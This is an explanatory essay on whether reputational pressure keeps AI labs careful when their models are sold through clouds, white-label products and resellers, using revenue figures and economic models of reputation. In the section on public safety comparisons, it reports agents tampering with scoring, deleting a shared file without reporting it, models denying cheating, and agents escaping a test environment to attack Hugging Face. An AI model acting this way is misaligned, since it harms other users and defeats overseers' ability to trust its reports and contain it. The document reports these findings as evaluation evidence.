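# Does reputational pressure keep AI companies careful when their models are sold through other businesses?

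## How frontier models reach users through other companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies, known as labs, train these models and sell access to them. Each of these three runs an app under its own brand (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), but much of the use happens through other companies' products. An accountant may use a model inside accounting software, a programmer inside a code editor, and a bank's customer in a chat window with the bank's logo on it. The business between the lab and the user in each case is called an intermediary.

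Labs spend money on testing their models, watching for misuse and blocking dangerous requests. The law requires some of this, but labs also fear scandal, because a bad reputation loses them customers. That fear is a less reliable motive when users don't know whose model wrote the answer, and how much less reliable depends on the details of the sale.

### One request, six routes

A bookkeeper who wants a summary of a client's letter from the tax office can send the request to a frontier model in six ways.

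| Route | Name she sees | Who can read the letter | Who can cut off access | Who holds her contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own app | The lab's | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| The lab's API | The lab's | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| A cloud platform | The cloud's and the lab's | The cloud; the lab too, where its terms allow | The cloud or the lab | The lab, the cloud or both |
| A white-label product | The product's | The product's maker, and the lab or cloud behind it | The maker, for one user; the lab or cloud, for the whole product | The product's maker |
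| A fine-tuned model | Usually the product's | The product's maker and whoever runs the model | The maker, or whoever runs the model | The product's maker |
| An unofficial reseller | Usually the lab's, on the reseller's word | The reseller; the lab too, if the request reaches it | The reseller; the lab, by closing the reseller's accounts | The reseller, if anyone |

Here, a company "can read" text if the text passes in readable form through machines the company controls. Contracts often forbid staff to look at the text or require the company to delete it.

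When the bookkeeper uses the lab's own app, such as Anthropic's Claude, she has an account with the lab. If the summary is wrong, she knows whose model made the mistake.

The API is the interface through which another company's software sends requests to a model and gets answers back. The bookkeeper's firm writes a small program that sends letters to the lab, and the firm pays by the token, a fragment of a word. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, gives the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output, so a two-page letter and a short summary cost about a cent. The bookkeeper's firm chose the lab and holds the account, but its staff may see only a button marked "summarise".

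A cloud platform is a computing provider, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, that sells access to labs' models to its own customers. A firm that already rents computing power from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill. Reuters obtained a confidential copy of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, and 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* summarizes Reuters's findings in Chinese. Anthropic signs contracts directly with these customers, sets the price and counts itself as the party delivering the service. The cloud platform bills the customers, collects the money and can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. At the end of 2025, cloud platforms were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, up from 42% a year earlier.

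Anthropic's terms for its most capable models let it keep monitoring them when another company hosts them. Its *Covered Models* policy applies the same rules in Anthropic's own apps, its API and all three big clouds. By default, Anthropic keeps requests and answers for at least 30 days, and automated systems scan them for harmful content. Its usage policy and enforcement systems also apply on all these platforms. Older Claude models stay under whatever agreement the customer already had, so what Anthropic can see when a model runs on another company's cloud varies from model to model.

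A white-label product is sold under one company's name but runs on another company's model. The company that builds it is a downstream developer, a term that also covers anyone who modifies a lab's model. Suppose a bookkeeper enters a letter into the "assistant" in her accounting software. Her contract is with the software company, which reads the letter and forwards it to the lab as one of thousands of requests from a single business account. Unless the software company passes along some identifier, the lab cannot tell her from any other user. It can then only warn the developer or close the account, which would shut out everyone who uses the product.

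The model behind a product can also change while the product's name stays the same, so customers may not notice. Spellbook, which sells a contract-review tool to lawyers, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

Some products of this kind show users which lab's model they are using. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) points out that GitHub Copilot and Cursor, two widely used coding assistants, let users choose from a menu of models by name. But a business can also depend on a lab without knowing it. Rework, a software vendor's blog, argues that companies using the AI features of Salesforce, the sales software company, are Anthropic customers whether they think of themselves that way or not. The blog bases this on Salesforce's stake in Anthropic, which is weak evidence about which model answers any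 given request.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on extra data to change how it behaves. An accounting software company might fine-tune a model on thousands of tax letters. If the lab hosts the result, the bookkeeper's letter still passes through the lab's machines, much as it would with a white-label product. But if the lab has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own computers, and the lab can't see the traffic or cut off access. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model this way, starting from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Sacra notes that this approach gives companies like Cursor more control over cost and behaviour and keeps the customer relationship inside their own product. Responsibility for the model's behaviour also becomes harder to assign, since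 a bad answer might come from the original training or from the changes.

Unofficial resellers sell model access without the lab's permission. Researchers who audit these services call them shadow APIs. A reseller can open accounts with a lab and route customers' requests through them, or it can send the requests to a cheaper model and keep the difference. Customers may therefore see the lab's brand on the reseller's page when the lab had nothing to do with the answer, and they have no ready way to check. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that lets someone verify cryptographically that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. According to Sacra, Anthropic has no plans to deploy it.

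The size of the unauthorised trade is unclear. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's account of the amended prospectus. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion total. The estimate doesn't separate resale from other violations, so resale could account for most of it or very little.

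### How much of the business goes through the clouds

Anthropic's prospectus gives the best view of the scale. The shares below for 2023 to 2025 come from the Reuters report of September 2026. The 2026 share comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which drew it from the public version of the prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. The revenue totals come from Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). The last column multiplies each year's share by its revenue total.

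| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share sold through clouds | Sales through clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | about $4.5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | about $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | about $2.16 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | about $7.8 billion |

The share climbed steeply for two years and then levelled off, but the sums kept growing. Cloud providers handled more than three times as much money in half of 2026 as in all of 2025. The last two rows are not quite comparable, because the 2025 share counts Amazon and Google, while the 2026 share also counts Microsoft, according to 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026). *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) dates the 48% to January through September. However, McEachran was writing on 28 October, and Anthropic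 did not add accounts running to September until an amendment on 2 November, so it is safer to treat the 48% as a half-year figure.

Anthropic's accounting slightly inflates the share of its revenue that comes through cloud providers. It counts the full price the customer pays as revenue and treats the cloud provider's cut, about 16% or $351 million in 2025, as a marketing cost. If it counted only what was left after that cut, the 2025 share would be closer to 43%.

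No directly comparable figure is available for OpenAI. The big cloud companies sell its models too, but the two labs account for such sales differently, as City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* explains. The closest figure comes from leaked accounts. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) reports that Microsoft paid $303 million of OpenAI's $13.07 billion in 2025 revenue, or about 2%. The purpose of that payment is unknown, so it should not be read as the share of revenue that came through clouds. OpenAI also has a far larger direct audience than Anthropic, with more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week by August 2026. Anthropic's dependence on clouds may therefore be unusual among the labs.

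Claude's brand remains visible in this kind of sale, at least to the business that pays, so the 48% should not be treated as the part of the business that the public cannot see. A company shopping on Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for models, picks Claude by name, and Amazon advertises that it sells Claude. Anthropic also promotes these sales channels. In a funding statement carried by its investor GIC, it says Claude was the first frontier model on all three of the largest clouds.

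The remaining 52% is no more transparent. It includes software companies that buy directly from Anthropic's API and put their own name on the result. Two customers that Anthropic did not name each supplied about $550 million, or 12% of its 2025 revenue. 程 reports that some investors guess they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If the guess is right, roughly a quarter of that year's revenue came from products carrying another company's name, though both let users see which model they are using. Revenue was less concentrated in the first nine months of 2026, when no customer exceeded 10% and the top five together made up about 25%.

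The accounts show that a lab's revenue depends more on businesses than on individuals. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers paying by usage, many of whom can cut back or leave with little or no notice. About 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, accounted for 74% of revenue in the twelve months to September, and about 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest.

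### Penalties, traceability and two kinds of harm

A reputational penalty is the business a firm loses because others learn of its conduct, apart from any fines and damages. If an accounting software company stops using an AI lab's model after reading about a data leak, the fees the lab loses are a reputational penalty, but a court award to the people whose data leaked is not.

The reputational penalty a lab should expect for a harm is roughly the chance that someone notices the harm, times its traceability, times the business at stake. Traceability is the chance that a harm, once noticed, is correctly linked to the firm that could have prevented it. If traceability drops from 90% to 30% and nothing else changes, the expected penalty falls by two-thirds. A lab may also be blamed for a failure it had no part in, such as when an unofficial reseller passes off a cheap model as the lab's famous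 one.

Who suffers the harm matters as much as how the model reached the user. Buyer harm is harm to the business paying for the model. Suppose a bookkeeper's software misreads a deadline in a letter, and her firm has to cover the client's late fee. The firm knows what went wrong, can invoke its contract with the supplier, and can switch to another one. The supplier knows which lab it pays for the model.

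Third-party harm falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. For example, a fraudster might use the same model, through another product, to write convincing letters that appear to come from the tax office, and a pensioner might send him her savings. The fraudster has no reason to complain, because the product did what he wanted. The pensioner probably doesn't know that a model wrote the letter, let alone which company's model it was, and she has no subscription to cancel.

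Some people think reputational pressure still works, because the businesses that buy models know which lab they are paying and can leave it. Others think intermediaries weaken the pressure, because each extra company between the lab and the victim makes the lab less likely to be blamed. Others argue that the law must keep labs careful, because people like the pensioner have no business to withdraw from the lab.

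## The case that reputation still keeps labs careful

The argument that reputation keeps sellers honest depends on repeat customers. A firm that cheats its regular buyers loses their future business, and that loss can outweigh what it saved by cutting corners. If the same holds for AI, a lab has reason to be careful as long as the businesses paying for its model know who made it, even if the people using the model have never heard of the lab.

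### What a seller stands to lose

The economists Klein and Leffler gave the argument its standard form in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). In their model, no court enforces contracts, managers do not value honesty for its own sake, and a cheated buyer can only stop buying. Buyers know which firm they are dealing with and tell each other at once when it cheats, so a firm that deceives one customer loses all its future sales.

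A seller in a fully competitive market will cheat even if that ends its future sales, because competition pushes the price down to the cost of production and those sales would earn nothing extra. Honesty is profitable only if the price stays above the costs that the firm could recover by shutting down. The firm then compares the steady profit from honest trade with the larger profit from one year of cheating. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, it stays honest unless that year would bring in more than eleven times its usual annual profit. Shapiro (1983) similarly found in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* that where buyers can't check quality in advance, good products have to sell above cost, or sellers will cut quality before anyone notices.

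Anthropic seems to earn a premium of this kind. Kahn reports that serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which left about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue for research, staff and everything else. After most of those other costs, its adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But the 85 cents is closer to the premium Klein and Leffler had in mind, because a lab can't recover the money it spent training a model when a customer leaves. Anthropic may not even save the cost of serving that customer, because it has committed to buying at least $475 billion of computing power and owes much of that sum however little its customers use.

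The premium could shrink, though. Anthropic warns investors that it may have to cut token prices, and a lab that sells near cost has little future profit to protect.

### A safeguard that pays for itself

Suppose a lab makes a profit of 100 a year from its customers and expects to do so indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, that business is worth 1,000 today. If somebody noticed a safety failure and people traced it to the lab, a fifth of the customers would leave for good, costing the lab 200. Each year there is a 10% chance that somebody notices a failure, and a 90% chance that people then trace it to the lab, so the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.90 × 200, or 18 a year. A safeguard that prevents the failure and costs 10 a year is therefore worth buying, even for managers who care only about money.

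Small changes to the example can reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Value of the lost business | Expected loss per year | Does the safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 18 | Yes |
| Profits grow by 5% a year | 400 | 36 | Yes |
| Customers return after two years | about 35 | about 3 | No |
| The safeguard prevents only half of failures | 200 | 18, of which it saves 9 | No |

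Growth gives labs more reason to be careful, and the leading labs are growing fast. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times what it had been a year earlier. McEachran reported in October that the company expected to go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, which makes sense only if investors expect large profits for many years. A scandal that cost it a fifth of those profits would be very expensive.

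How long customers stay away matters just as much. A business that leaves but returns when the next model comes out does the lab little damage. If traceability falls to 50%, the safeguard in this example only breaks even.

The 10% chance that somebody notices a failure may be too generous. In an earlier draft of his paper, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out what happens when buyers often miss poor quality. The price that keeps a seller careful is

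price = c + (r ÷ d) × (c − c₀)

where c is the cost of providing the promised quality, c₀ is the cost of the worst quality the seller could get away with, r is the discount rate per period, and d is the chance that buyers discover the true quality in any one period. Suppose careful service costs 60, careless service costs 40 and the discount rate is 10%. If buyers always find out after one period, a price of 62 keeps the seller careful. If they have one chance in ten of finding out, the price has to be 80. Shapiro's example of a quality that buyers may miss even after purchase is a product's safety features.

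Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, added that reputation rewards good quality only after a delay, so sellers choose lower quality than they would if buyers were fully informed. But reputation can still reward quality when customers can't fully assess a product even after using it. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that better firms had more customers in such markets, because fewer left dissatisfied and word of mouth brought in others.

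### Business buyers

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know who sold them the product and hear quickly when a seller cheats. Members of the public who use an AI model often don't know which lab made it and don't hear quickly if the lab cheats. The business that pays the lab necessarily knows which lab it is, and is more likely to hear quickly about any cheating.

Selling through another business may even increase the pressure on a lab. A bookkeeper can't test the model inside her accounting software, and her subscription is too small to matter to a lab. The company that sells the software can run tests, compare suppliers and move all of its thousands of customers to another model at once. Its own name is on the product, so it also has reason to avoid a supplier that would embarrass it.

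Large buyers can put pressure on a lab without a public scandal. If either of Anthropic's two biggest customers had left in 2025, the loss would have shown up in its accounts. Klein and Leffler also cite work by the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay, who found in 1963 that businesses rarely relied on formal contracts or legal threats to hold each other to their promises. The prospect of losing future business mattered more, though Klein and Leffler call his evidence sketchy.

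Buyers can only apply this pressure if they can leave, and a survey suggests that many can, with some effort. In October 2026 VentureBeat asked people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees whether their company had replaced the model in a working product over the past year. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% said yes. Of those, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% said more than a month, and only 13% found it almost effortless. A few weeks of engineering is a modest effort to get away from a supplier that has leaked a company's data, but it is probably enough to deter a buyer who is only mildly worried.

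Many of Anthropic's contracts don't commit customers to stay, which makes leaving even easier. In June 2026, according to Kahn, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future service, or about four months' revenue at the rate of the first half of the year. Anthropic is trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. Customers who accept are less able to punish the lab by leaving.

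The claim that business buyers are experts is weaker. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) covers a separate September survey, in which 27% of responding businesses didn't know, or couldn't say with confidence, which of their models were open-weight (meaning the developer had published the weights). A company unsure of something so basic is unlikely to have examined a lab's safety testing.

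### What Anthropic tells investors about its reputation

Anthropic acknowledges that a damaged reputation could reduce its sales. The main example in its prospectus is a dispute with the US government, which *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and that customers may delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

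This is evidence that reputation affects sales, but not that it makes labs careful. Anthropic got into this trouble by restricting how a customer could use its models, so if other buyers stay away as a result, they will be punishing the lab for caution.

A risk section is also weak evidence about what managers believe. Companies list every danger they can think of, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue, and Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the filing as a whole plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, because the company wants investors to see a normal business. If he is right, Anthropic's managers don't expect expensive safeguards to appeal to investors.

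Outside observers have made the commercial case for safety more boldly. A writer on brands argues in the newsletter The Sociology of Business that Anthropic has always competed on trust, that this trust "carries a premium", and that corporate clients choose Claude because Anthropic seems to be the opposite of OpenAI. That would be the kind of premium Klein and Leffler describe, but the writer is interpreting the brand and gives no evidence of the clients' own reasons.

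### Public comparisons of models

Buyers can't reward safer models unless they know which ones are safer. Until recently, most of what they knew came from the labs' own tests. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a free public record of how models perform on 17 sets of safety tests. It opened with reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private to keep them out of training data.

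One set of tests measures how often an AI agent cheats, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Across 25 such scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

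The gap between the top and bottom models is too wide to be chance, but the order among the leaders is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Scores also differ widely between models from the same lab. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a customer worried about Gemini 3.8 Flash could switch models and stay with Google. Google would keep the account and still have a reason to improve its products.

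Another set of tests covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. Google did best on these tests. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A buyer therefore has to know which danger matters most to its business before it can make much use of the rankings.

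Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that he hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in safety. Trade publications covered the results within a week, including TechRadar, which reported the cheating scores in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so buyers have some reason to want a second opinion.

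Public tests can reveal weak safeguards before anyone suffers an attack, which customer complaints can't do. Gray Swan measures how easily an attacker can get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. On the chemical test, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. These figures carry the lab's name whichever company sells the model.

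Comparing models gives buyers less power when every model fails. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that it had tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A customer who read that had good reason to distrust the whole industry but no obvious alternative supplier.

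### What buyers weigh

Businesses may know all this and still choose on price and capability. CFi.CN's *企业AI采用前最看重3C而非模型基准性能* (2026) reports that Arsalan Tavakoli-Shiraji, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, says corporate buyers care far more about whether the AI understands their business, what it costs, and whether they can control it than about benchmark rankings. He says buyers have wanted more control since reports of agents misbehaving, but don't want to rely entirely on the lab for it. Databricks sells to those buyers, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, safety-minded customers will spend some of their money on their own controls, and labs will feel less pressure to improve the model.

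Buyers do worry about cost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern about it "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). In VentureBeat's September survey, 23% of businesses named the price of tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11% a month earlier, though more than three-quarters still didn't name it. The survey covered returns, computing equipment and planned purchases, so it doesn't show whether buyers would pay more for a safer model.

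An incident in July 2026 offers a rough test of how customers behave. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later, so the failure was public and nobody doubted whose agents were responsible. Yet Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, mainly because customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. The test is rough because no customer's product had failed, and OpenAI might have done even better without the incident. Still, there is no sign here that a fifth of OpenAI's customers left.

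OpenAI's newest models have the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests. This could be because embarrassment pushed the company to fix the problem, or because OpenAI simply wanted agents that finish their work, since a customer who pays for a task gets nothing from an agent that fakes it.

Mowshowitz also lists data retention among Anthropic's difficulties that quarter, in connection with its Fable model. Anthropic keeps requests to its most capable models, and many companies don't want a supplier holding their data. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) reports that retention terms can matter more to corporate buyers than benchmark scores. Those buyers sensibly want to protect themselves from a leak, but Anthropic uses the retained requests to catch people who are trying to harm others.

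## The case that intermediaries weaken the pressure

Reputational pressure works only if customers blame the right company. When one company trains a model, another hosts it and a third builds a product on it, a customer may never find out which of them caused a failure. Several researchers argue that the companies often can't tell either.

### How far each company can see

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, build on the old "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Software has long had this problem because teams write it. AI services add to it because a component often stays on its supplier's machines, where the supplier can change it after the product that uses it is on sale.

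Cobbe and her colleagues call the limit of what a company can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those companies deal with, but it usually knows little beyond that. The lab whose model the bookkeeper's software uses knows the software company, but probably not the bookkeeper, and certainly not the client whose tax letter she is summarising.

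Even when a lab and a software company know about each other, the lab knows how it trained and tested the model but not what people will use it for, while the software company knows the use but can't inspect the training. As a result, often nobody can judge the risk of using that model for that purpose. This is a problem for the argument that business buyers keep labs careful, which assumes that buyers are experts who will spot a failure and punish the supplier. Cobbe and colleagues point out that buyers may not notice a fault until the product does something odd, and may then struggle to work out where in the chain it began.

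Suppliers don't always pass on what they know. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason. In other cases a supplier doesn't realise it has created a risk, or the risk appears only when somebody combines its technology with another company's.

This can happen through system prompts, which are standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user types anything. The lab can write one, and the software company can add its own. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation sees only the instructions it wrote, although all of them shape the answer. If the bookkeeper's assistant tells her that a deadline doesn't matter, the cause could be the model, either company's instructions, or a conflict between the two sets.

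*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an imaginary support chatbot for a company's staff. A worker types that he is feeling overwhelmed. One component retrieves his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. An open-weight model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the employer receives a formal report about the worker, who was only having a bad afternoon. Each component might have passed its own safety test. Neumann and Singh compare such a chain to a blended soup, in which nobody can pick out the ingredient that tastes wrong. Publishing the model's weights doesn't make the fault traceable, because the companies around the model can still keep their own parts hidden.

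So traceability can fail in two ways, which *No One to Blame* (2026) lists as separate conditions. Responsibility can get lost between organisations, and the cause can be impossible to trace through the system itself. Printing the lab's name on every product would help with the first problem, but the bookkeeper still wouldn't know whether the lab or the software company had caused her bad answer.

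### Who needs whom

Cobbe and colleagues also doubt that buyers have much power over their suppliers. A customer may depend on a large provider for its whole product, while the provider has many customers and depends little on any one of them. Small customers typically have to accept the standard contract or go without the service. Providers use those contracts to disclaim legal responsibility for what happens when people use the service, and to reserve the right to change or withdraw it. Cobbe and colleagues think providers deliberately arrange things this way to keep control of their technology while avoiding blame for it.

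This described the market better in 2023, when, by their account, businesses could buy OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud. Buyers now have more choice, and nearly half the companies in VentureBeat's October survey had replaced a model within a year. Anthropic's accounts support both views. In 2025 it could not have ignored either of its two largest customers. In 2026 its revenue was less concentrated, and most of its customers were far too small for their departure to matter.

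The accountability argument's bigger weakness is that it rests mainly on reasoning about how these chains work, with little measurement. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations supply which others. Cobbe and colleagues also describe a market consolidating around a few large providers. That should make it easier to guess who is behind a product, because a journalist would have few companies to ask.

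### Someone else's job

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most accepted that AI could do harm but thought that someone earlier or later in the supply chain should deal with it.

A researcher who worked on general methods compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. He said he didn't know how to stop a buyer from using the equipment to make gun barrels, because he didn't make the gun. An engineer who had assembled a translation demo from existing parts did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, and said the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. The technical lead of a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was much closer to the users, but he was glad that programme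 managers stood between him and them, and was trying to talk to customers even less.

One interviewee knew all his clients and was confident that none was doing harm, but expected to lose track once he had 10,000 of them. Another worried that raising ethics with every customer would drive business away. Companies that required an ethics assessment sometimes gave the paperwork to contractors.

Yet the same interviews contain some of the better evidence that reputational pressure can reach a supplier through the businesses it sells to. One company cancelled a customer's contract after the press reported that the customer was using the software unethically. The interviewee who described this thought that owners act because public opinion of a company's morals affects its profits. The virtual-reality company screened its customers, and its technical lead worried about depending on Facebook for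 headsets because he didn't trust Facebook. Even the translation engineer was somewhat concerned that his demo would carry his employer's logo.

These developers responded to publicity, which covers only some harms. Widder and Nafus found that developers paid attention mainly to harms that had already caused public concern and fitted neatly into a task, such as narrow kinds of bias and breaches of privacy. Other harms tended to go unexamined.

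The study is small, predates ChatGPT, and examines engineers' attitudes, which may matter less than their employers' budgets. An engineer who feels no responsibility for misuse can still work at a lab that spends heavily to prevent it because its managers fear a scandal.

### When people blame AI in general

People who don't know which lab made a model can still blame "AI", which hurts every lab a little, including the careful ones. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) was a first attempt to model how a group's reputation results from its members' conduct. In the extreme case, described in the 1993 working paper, outsiders can never observe what individual members have done, so no member has any reason to protect the group's reputation.

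Tirole's main example is corruption. Some people in the model are always honest and some always cheat, while the rest cheat when it pays. Everyone deals with a new partner each period, and a partner who learns that someone has cheated before offers worse terms. In the simplest version, each new partner has the same chance, x, of learning about past cheating. Honesty then pays for the opportunists only if

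gain from cheating < x × δ × (value of good terms − value of bad terms)

where δ is the value today of one unit of next period's money. Suppose that cutting corners saves 10 a period, good terms are worth 30 more than bad ones, and δ is 0.9. The chance of discovery then has to be above 37%. Below that, an opportunist does better by cheating, however valuable a good name might be.

A group's bad reputation can also last. In Tirole's model, one period in which everybody cheats can leave a group corrupt for good, even after the original offenders have gone. Newcomers arrive under suspicion, gain little by behaving well, and so behave badly, which confirms the suspicion. If labs behave like this group, a scandal at one could make the others less careful, because they gain less from a good record when customers distrust the whole industry.

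Applying this to labs takes some interpretation, because Tirole wrote about officials and about workers within a firm. His closest example is a carmaker. Car buyers don't know who assembled their car, so they judge the brand, and the carmaker fires workers who do poor work. Similarly, users of accounting software built on a lab's model blame the software, and the company that sells it can drop the lab. But Tirole notes that a firm can't build a reputation for quality if it can't observe its workers' conduct. A software company has the same trouble disciplining its supplier if it can't tell whether the model or its own instructions caused a bad answer.

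Suppose five labs of equal size share a reputation because the public can't tell them apart. Each has a 10% chance every year of a failure that somebody notices, and each failure costs the industry 200 because some customers give up on AI. A safeguard that prevented one lab's failures would save the industry 20 a year on average, but that lab would save only 4 because it bears a fifth of the losses. If the safeguard costs 10 a year, no lab gains by buying it alone, even though each would pay 10 and save 20 if all five bought it.

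Sharing a reputation can raise quality. Fleckinger (2024) studied markets in which inspectors or certifiers identify some good products and buyers judge the rest by the producer's group. Sharing a reputation led the more efficient producers to try harder, and total quality could end up higher than if each producer had its own. But such groups tended to break up unless members paid one another, which is a reason to expect a lab with a good safety record to want its name on the product.

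### The safeguard at 20% traceability

The same arithmetic applies to a lab with its own reputation if people rarely trace failures to it. In the earlier example, a safeguard costing 10 a year prevented an expected loss of 18. If the chance that people trace a failure to the lab falls from 90% to 20% and nothing else changes, the expected loss falls to 0.10 × 0.20 × 200, or 4 a year, so a lab that cares only about money no longer buys the safeguard.

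Even if the lab's profits grow by 5% a year, the lost business is worth 400 and the expected loss is 8, which is still less than the safeguard's cost of 10. With no growth and 20% traceability, the safeguard would break even only if half the customers left for good. The lab would still buy a safeguard that cost 3, so low traceability reduces what a lab spends on safeguards but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

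People may blame some of one lab's failures on another lab. This doesn't restore the incentive to buy the safeguard, because the wrongly blamed lab loses that business either way.

The 20% is only an illustration. It is plausible for the pensioner who loses her savings to a letter that a model wrote, but probably too low for the bookkeeper, since her software company at least knows which lab it pays.

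### A lab with no name to lose

These sums count only the business that a lab loses when people blame it directly. A lab might also lose money because its customers get the blame, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much difference that makes. In the paper's model, one provider sells an AI model to several competing firms. When something goes wrong, the firms bear all the reputational losses and penalties, and the provider bears none directly.

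Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency looks foolish. The agencies can train the model further on their own data, or pay the provider to make it safer before they get it. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
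3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Everyone in the model anticipates later steps, so Tsoy solves it backwards from the last one. Tsoy measures safety by the amount of data used to train the AI model to avoid accidents. More data means fewer accidents, but each extra batch helps less than the one before. The provider's data is also less useful to a firm than the firm's own, because it is less specific to the firm's work. To each firm, n units of the provider's data are worth n^ρ units of its own, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the data transfers. When ρ is 0.5, 25 units from the provider are worth 5 of the firm's own.

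Each firm has a target level of safety, beyond which more data would cost more than the accidents it prevented:

target = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

Here b is the cost, per unit the firm sells, of the accidents that training could prevent, and A is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs. λ is the price of a unit of the firm's data, and β is how quickly accidents fall as the amount of data grows. The firm counts what the provider has already done toward the target and buys only the rest, so it buys nothing if the provider has already reached the target.

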